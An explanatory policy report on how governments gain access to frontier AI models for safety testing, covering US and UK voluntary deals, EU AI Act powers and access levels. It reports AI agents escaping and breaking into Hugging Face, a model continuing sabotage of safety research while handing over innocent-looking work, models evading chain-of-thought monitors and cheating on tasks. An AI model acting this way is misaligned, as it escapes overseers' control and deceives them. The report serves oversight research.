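Developers have their own reasons for agreeing. Officials with classified knowledge can find problems that company staff would miss, and a company would usually prefer to learn of them before its customers do. AISI's testing before release has identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft also made a similar agreement with Britain. OpenAI has asked American policymakers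 to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which suggests that the company sees some value in the tests.

### The case against relying on it

Developers who give access voluntarily can stop giving it, and they may do so because someone else wants them to. In September, a request from the White House was enough to make the companies stop giving AISI access. AISI had agreements with the companies, but the White House was not bound by them and had far more influence over the companies than Britain did.

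A British law might not have solved this problem. Faced with a legal demand from Britain and a contrary request from the US government, Anthropic could have kept the model out of Britain altogether. But a law would at least have required the company to make that choice openly, whereas under the voluntary arrangement Britain learned about the situation partly from the press.

The possibility that a company will withdraw access can also weaken the position of testers who never lose it. Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw a week before a launch. It can press the company to delay, or publish a harsh report afterwards, but it will need the company's permission to test the next model in a few months. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason.

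On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The break with Anthropic had not yet become public.

Critics of the voluntary system in the United States disagree about whether it is too weak or too strict. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

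Both criticisms have some merit. A company that sells to the US government, or that remembers what happened to Mythos 5 in June, may feel it can't refuse, while a company with less to lose can ignore the framework. The framework may therefore put the most pressure on developers that were already willing to cooperate and do little about the others.

Taking part also has drawbacks. Officials may ask searching questions about how a company designed its model, what data it used and what its own testers found. The Congressional Research Service also noted that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. A smaller company that doesn't know the rules might reasonably decline to take part.

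### Who and what remains outside

In June, Meta was the only large American developer without an agreement to share its models, and the administration was pressing it by email to sign. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. It attended the White House briefing in August, but neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced an agreement since.

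Chinese developers are outside the framework because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and they have little reason to show that government an unreleased model. They could also worry that anything they handed over would end up with American intelligence. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

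Officials can test these open models only once everyone else has them too. If a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, American and British testers might get only the access a customer has, or none. The United States has considered measures such as restricting trade with Chinese developers or making American companies that host their models liable for security breaches. Those measures could limit the use of a model, but they would not let officials test it before release.

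Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption for open models could also give Chinese open-source companies a boost. An American company with a closed model may wait up to 30 days for a review, while a rival with an open model can publish its weights immediately. But a voluntary framework that included open models would not have covered Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and would have slowed only the American developers that agreed to take part.

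Models that a developer never plans to release are even harder for governments to access. A developer may ask the government about any model under development, but the order's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to partners, which these models don't have. CAISI has tested some models that remained unreleased under its agreements, but the company still has to offer them. Unreleased models can also cause harm, as when a research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

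## What access can a government compel by law?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lets officials order a developer to give them access to a frontier model and fine it if it refuses. The European Commission enforces the Act against model developers through the AI Office. This enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). By early December the Commission had sent developers many questions, but it had not publicly ordered any of them to hand over a model for testing.

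The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which could do harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model, which the act calls the provider, must assess and reduce dangers such as cyber attacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

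### Documents before tests

Suppose an American company sells such a model in the EU, and officials suspect that it is much better at breaking into networks than the company has told them. They would normally start by talking to the company. In an official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

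The mildest formal power is a request for information under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act. The Commission can ask for the documents the act already requires the company to keep, and for anything else it needs to check whether the company is obeying the law. It must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, list what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

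*Article 92*, from the same European Commission edition, lets the officials test the model themselves on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the company is complying with the act, but only if the information they obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, which doesn't require them to ask for documents first. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, which are the models that matter most here.

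The Commission could order a test of a frontier model without waiting for documents or for a formal alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The act mentions such an alert only as a leading example of a reason to investigate. Summaries of the law sometimes miss this. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, wrote that the office can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if the panel issues an alert. The Commission would still have to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it could more easily defend the order in court as proportionate if it had tried milder steps first.

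The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access. This step is optional, so the company can't delay the test by refusing to talk.

### The access order

The Commission then issues a decision that specifies what the company must provide and by when. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 allows the Commission to ask for an API, internal access, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The access can equal or exceed what the company's own employees have, but it has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, officials would have trouble justifying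 a demand for the weights if they wanted to find out how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

The order can also set minimum speeds and capacity. Slow access can ruin a test. Suppose officials set 50 hacking tasks and allow ten attempts at each, and the model needs 200 steps per attempt. The model would then have to give 100,000 answers. If the company's server gave one answer every 30 seconds and handled one attempt at a time, the test would take about five weeks.

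The Commission can require the company to switch off any logs that would record the Commission's tests, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. That removes one of the main drawbacks of testing through a developer's API, but officials would still need a way to check that the logs were off. Switching off the logs also makes it harder to detect an intruder who has taken over a tester's account.

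### The choice of experts

The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose them from the scientific panel, through an open call or by ordinary public procurement. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer before making the appointment. It must also consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission.

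The Commission must also consider an expert's contracts with other developers. If it wanted Apollo Research to test a Google model, it would have to consider Apollo's current work inside OpenAI. That work would not automatically disqualify Apollo. A stricter rule could leave the Commission with few people to choose from, because many experienced testers have worked with the leading companies. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

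### Measures and fines

*Article 93*, again in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The power to test is therefore important, because the company's documents alone would not meet that condition. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

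Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before this process ends, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act. A developer might challenge this in court, arguing that the Commission has used an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the legislature did not grant, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the act do not mention interim measures.

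The maximum fine for refusing access is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* as published by the European Commission. The same limit applies to the other breaches listed in the article. Christoph gives the maximum as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from a different part of the act, on misleading information about AI systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, rather than the €200 million that Christoph's figures imply.

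Before fining a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process is slow. The Commission opened cases against several companies within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a company refused to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

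### The powers in use

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The headline figure of 30 companies therefore overstates how much of this activity concerned dangerous capabilities.

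In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That finding would help the Commission justify a compliance evaluation, which it can conduct only when it lacks sufficient information. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

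The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it would find it hard to use any weights it ordered a developer to hand over. Some supporters of the law wanted a faster start. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

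### Models that are not on the market

The Commission's power is most doubtful over models that a company has not released. Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, but SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the act's definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that an unreleased research model is not legally a general-purpose AI model and that the Commission therefore has no right to examine it.

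The Commission has given two accounts of when its rules apply. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says that developers must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position is easiest to defend for a model that the company eventually sells, since the company would then have to show that it had handled the risks properly during development. In October, however, an official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face made the rules apply.

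The escape theory has an awkward consequence. If the law reaches a research model only after it has broken out, the Commission can investigate an accident but cannot order a test that might have prevented it. It is also hard to find in the definition, which contains no exception for escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, go further and say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

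A model that a company uses only internally is a slightly different case, because the company may be using it for real work rather than research. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, suggests that internal use generally does not count as placing a model on the market if the use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a court could decide either way.

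The Commission might get around the problem by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic control risks in general, instead of asking about the model. It can do this because both companies sell other models in the EU. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach could produce documents and perhaps a fine, but it would not clearly entitle the Commission to run the research model.

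Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

### Developers outside the EU

The act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If the company has a representative in the EU, the Commission can send its requests there. But the representative may be a small office or an outside firm, while the model runs on computers in Texas. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview staff only for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, not for the models themselves, so if a company refuses access to its model, officials cannot simply enter its premises and run the model themselves.

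The Commission has to rely on the company's wish to do business in Europe. It can fine the company and seek payment from its European assets, or restrict sales of the model. These measures are a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but much less of one to a developer that has no European business or is willing to give it up.

The developer's own government can also obstruct access. In May, before the Commission had its powers, Anthropic proposed giving its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They then argued for months about the type and scope of access, and White House limits on foreign use complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but was not going to get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission described this as the result of "constructive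 engagement" with Anthropic and mentioned no legal order. The episode therefore doesn't test Article 92, but it shows that a contrary demand from Washington could obstruct an EU order, just as it could a British law.

An EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that such trouble with access could happen again. The official also said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers on American firms because it depends on American technology. Soares reported in July that President Trump had threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google €890 million under another law.

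### Proposals in Britain and the United States

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but argued that AISI depended on companies' cooperation and had no link to a regulator that could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A legal right of access would reduce AISI's dependence on cooperation, but it would not create a link to a regulator.

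Narayan, the AI minister, had defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament five days earlier, while accepting that legislation could eventually play a part. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that any such law would have to specify whether officials test only the model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and network access. A law covering only the model could miss the abilities that those tools add. By August the government had announced no compulsory testing, and AISI still relied on companies' consent when it resumed testing new American models in the autumn. The institute's plan was still a proposal in December.

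American legislators have proposed going further than the EU. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and provide information on request, including code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a system without complying, a condition the EU's act does not impose, and the penalty for a breach would be at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

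### China's assessment before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can also inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. The rules remain in force as of December 2026.

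The assessment differs a good deal from what AISI or CAISI does. Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them and must get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. It may run this test itself or hire someone to do it. The state can block a release, but much of the evidence comes from questions the developer wrote. The 2023 measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, which leaves a gap for internal models much like the EU's.

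### The argument over compulsion

Opponents of compulsory testing worry about delay. If a company can't release a model until the most thorough tests are finished, and those tests take several weeks, every launch will be weeks late. Security teams that could use the model to find flaws in their own systems would have to wait too. This is a good argument against requiring approval with no time limit, but a weaker one against a right of access. Under the EU's rules, a company can keep selling a model while the Commission tests it, unless the Commission orders otherwise. A legislature that wanted testing before release could set a deadline after which the company was free to launch.

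The risk to trade secrets is harder to dismiss. A developer's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce. The EU requires its experts to keep information confidential, and the Commission must assess their security protocols before it appoints them. Because punishing a leak would not undo it, it is safer to keep the weights on the developer's computers and let the testers work there, which the EU regulation allows. The Commission will need specific security plans before it asks for weights. In May it could not yet give reporters such plans for its access to models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

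Compulsion could also reduce the candour that supporters of voluntary access value, since an engineer who knows that a remark may lead to a fine will want a lawyer present. The EU tries to limit this effect by starting with dialogue and by taking a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Officials with an employee's level of access can also look up much of what they would otherwise have to ask about. But they may still need an engineer's help to know where to look, because a company may have hundreds of saved versions of a model.

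Finally, a developer can avoid the law by not offering its models in the country or region where it applies. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images, released in 2024, excluded people and companies based in the EU. If testing became burdensome enough, other developers might do the same, and Europeans would lose useful products while their governments learned nothing about the models. Large developers would lose a great deal of revenue by leaving, so most would probably accept some testing first. Leaving would not remove the danger either, because a model that isn't available in Europe could still break into computers there.

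## How deep into the model does a tester need to see?

Testers can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions, but some dangers don't show up in its answers. Computer scientists distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability of each word. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model and retrain it. The EU can order a developer to provide any of these, while testers in Britain and the United States get only the access the developer agrees to give.

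In early 2024, outside testers of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. A tester who can only ask the model questions can find failures but can't show that there are none, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. A tester who can see the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently and may find their causes.

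### What each kind of access makes possible

A tester who can only query the model can give it a fixed set of questions, try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards, or have it work as an agent on a practice network. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes query access as the minimum for an informative audit. The great strength of query access is that the tester can observe what the model does without needing a theory of how it works inside.

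Testing a helpful-only version still counts as black-box access. So does testing with the prompt and answer filters switched off, if the developer allows it. Testers can then tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, which is useful because an attacker might get past one but not the other.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide the raw version from customers. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, testers gave Claude models research tasks that another model had already begun to sabotage, and checked whether they continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. In 65% of the relevant cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but handed over work that looked innocent, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. A tester who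 saw only the finished work could easily have missed this. However, the chain of thought may be becoming less reliable. Forkast reported that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught far less than it had with the previous model.

Token probabilities can save a tester thousands of queries. A model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average. A tester would need about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the answer is four tokens long, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2, the tester can multiply them to get 0.001. This covers only the wording that the tester thought to check, because the same advice in other words has its own probability.

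Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Testers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns associated with lying, for example. They can also alter the activations and see how the answer changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs that the model suspected a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicions it wrote down. White-box access also provides gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input changed slightly. Testers can use gradients to search for a prompt that makes the model fail, rather than guessing at one.

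Further training helps show whether an ability is missing or only hidden. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a small open model. The model originally scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, and the methods lowered its score to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best prompts raised the score to no more than 39%. Retraining the model or altering it internally raised the score to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, which showed that most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining is also relevant to closed models, because a thief could retrain stolen weights and some developers let customers do limited training.

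Testers can study a model closely without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. They say this allows every white-box test and only prevents testers from copying the model. But a government with its own copy could keep its questions secret and return to exactly the same version a year later.

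### Information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat information and time as seriously as access to the model. They list four kinds of useful information: what went into the training data, how the developer will set up the model for customers, what the developer's own tests found, and how the safeguards work. A tester who knows which dangerous topics the developer left out of the training data can check whether the model learned about them anyway. Technical notes also save time. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for further training, and without notes an outsider would have to repeat that work.

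To answer some questions, a tester needs information about the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge. It could not have answered that from the models alone, because the answer also depends on how the companies monitor their agents.

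This was more than outsiders usually got. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, chains of thought or model internals. METR's work soon made the remark about chains of thought look dated, but access to training data and internals has changed much less.

Testers also need time to use the access they get. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

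The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the American framework, an agency can expect at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which is roughly the European code's minimum.

### Three levels of access

The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

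| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds further training, token probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, training towards a goal the tester defines, and full access to the filters |
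| **Information** | Outline of training topics, instructions and tools given to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and technical settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
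| **Standard in the EU code** | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| **Suggested use** | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

The link to the code is their own reading, and they acknowledge that others could interpret it differently. Their account of the lowest level is also a little inconsistent, since they say it leaves too little time to design new tests but give it the same 20 business days as the next level. Calling these levels a "minimum" also misleads readers about current practice, because testers who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week did not get even Access Level 1.

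Apollo Research suggests a simpler rule, under which outside testers would get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company could show that the outsiders didn't need it. Apollo tests models for these companies, so it would benefit from more access. But under this rule, outsiders' access would improve as the companies' own methods did.

### Does deeper access find more?

The biology experiment supports Casper and colleagues' argument, because retraining exposed knowledge that prompting mostly failed to reveal. An earlier contest that Goyal and colleagues mention also supports it. In that contest, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

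But methods that don't look inside the model sometimes work better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its habit, and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a helper model to write varied raw text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. The tools that read or altered activations all did worse than that. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

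The white-box tools did help with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Also, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that sometimes failed to use good evidence. A skilled human team might have done more with the activations. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a tester with white-box access will find more. It also shows the value of flexible black-box access, because the best tool fed the model text outside the usual chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

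A tester with deep access can still struggle to get a reliable result. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had a version with fewer safeguards, the raw chain of thought and information from inside OpenAI. It tried to estimate how long software tasks could take a human before the model's success rate fell to 50%. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

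### Trading access for data and computing power

A government that can't get deeper access may still be able to ask more questions or use more computers. Goyal and colleagues measured how far these can make up for one another. They trained a probe to play the part of the auditor. If *S* is everything the auditor is allowed to see, and *ψ* is the fact it wants to know, the probe *h* produces an estimate, *h*(*S*), that should be close to *ψ*. The researchers varied three resources:

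- access, from the model's final output inwards through its layers;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves connecting those that performed equally well. If a curve runs from deep access with little data to shallow access with plenty of data, the auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

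**Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, and trained each on 5,000 artificial examples. The auditor could make between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With medium-sized or large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap between the groups can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access is unsurprising, because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs.

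**Manipulated answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers, each trained on 2,000 examples, and between 1 and 1,400 queries per model. They scored the auditor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. The middle layer and queries beyond about 100 added almost nothing.

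**Lies.** For the last task, the researchers used four open-weight language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The auditor learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model, in which the model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Without seeing any of the model's layers, the auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With one layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Scores varied a good deal between models, and from the text of the replies alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

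The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a question from someone with harmful aims. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually slightly worsened the results on new lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

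One resource can therefore replace another, but only in some tasks. More queries substituted well for access in the fairness task, but they didn't help an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers in the manipulation task. In the lie task, they made up for the missing layers almost entirely on average, and entirely for Mistral. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about substitution. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which is very hard to find from outside even with full information about the training data. The two papers can be reconciled because extra queries help only when the outputs contain the evidence.

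The results are of little use for judging tests of dangerous capabilities. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes them somewhat optimistic. More importantly, the probes learned from examples already labelled honest or dishonest. Nobody can label in advance whether a new frontier model could break into a company's network, so testers have to get it to try. A helpful-only version of the model, further training and more time help them most with this, but Goyal and colleagues varied none of these. Governments could still use the method to decide what access to ask for. They should also take the failure on new lies seriously, since they won't know what form a new model's deception might take.

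### The security objection

Developers most fear the theft of their models' weights. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved versions of the model. Smaller leaks can also harm developers. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and testers who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another.

A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyber attack. Even an honest tester may write down ways around the safeguards, and those notes would be very useful to attackers. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single point of contact for testers. Casper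 and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

One remedy is a controlled interface that lets testers run their analyses without being able to download the weights. The developer can limit and log what each account does. Testers can also write their code using a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. But the interface has to be designed carefully, because someone who collects enough of the model's internal signals may be able to reconstruct part of it. The developer may also be able to see the test questions.

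Testers can instead work in a secure room at the company. This gives them more freedom than an interface does and makes it harder to take anything out, but they have to travel there and rely on the company's equipment. A government with classified questions would also have to trust that the room is secure enough to use them there.

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides' secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the usual dilemma: either the testers reveal their questions to the developer, or the developer hands over its weights. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The procedure works roughly like this:

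1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons and cyber attacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation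 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the extra computation at under 5%.

The protection was incomplete because the testers could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's services to verify the enclave. Google, which developed the model and owned the computers, was therefore also part of the checking process. The enclave kept the questions secret but did not give the testers a deeper view of the model, since they worked only with prompts and outputs.

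Nobody has yet publicly shown that this works for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 H100s, not counting working memory. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work. The pilot was still a large advance on the 2024 trial described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which AISI and Anthropic used an old open model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

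CAISI is also working on these methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that CAISI and OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the enclave software, would research ways to test models while keeping models, data and questions confidential. NIST has not announced a completed test of a frontier model under this research agreement.

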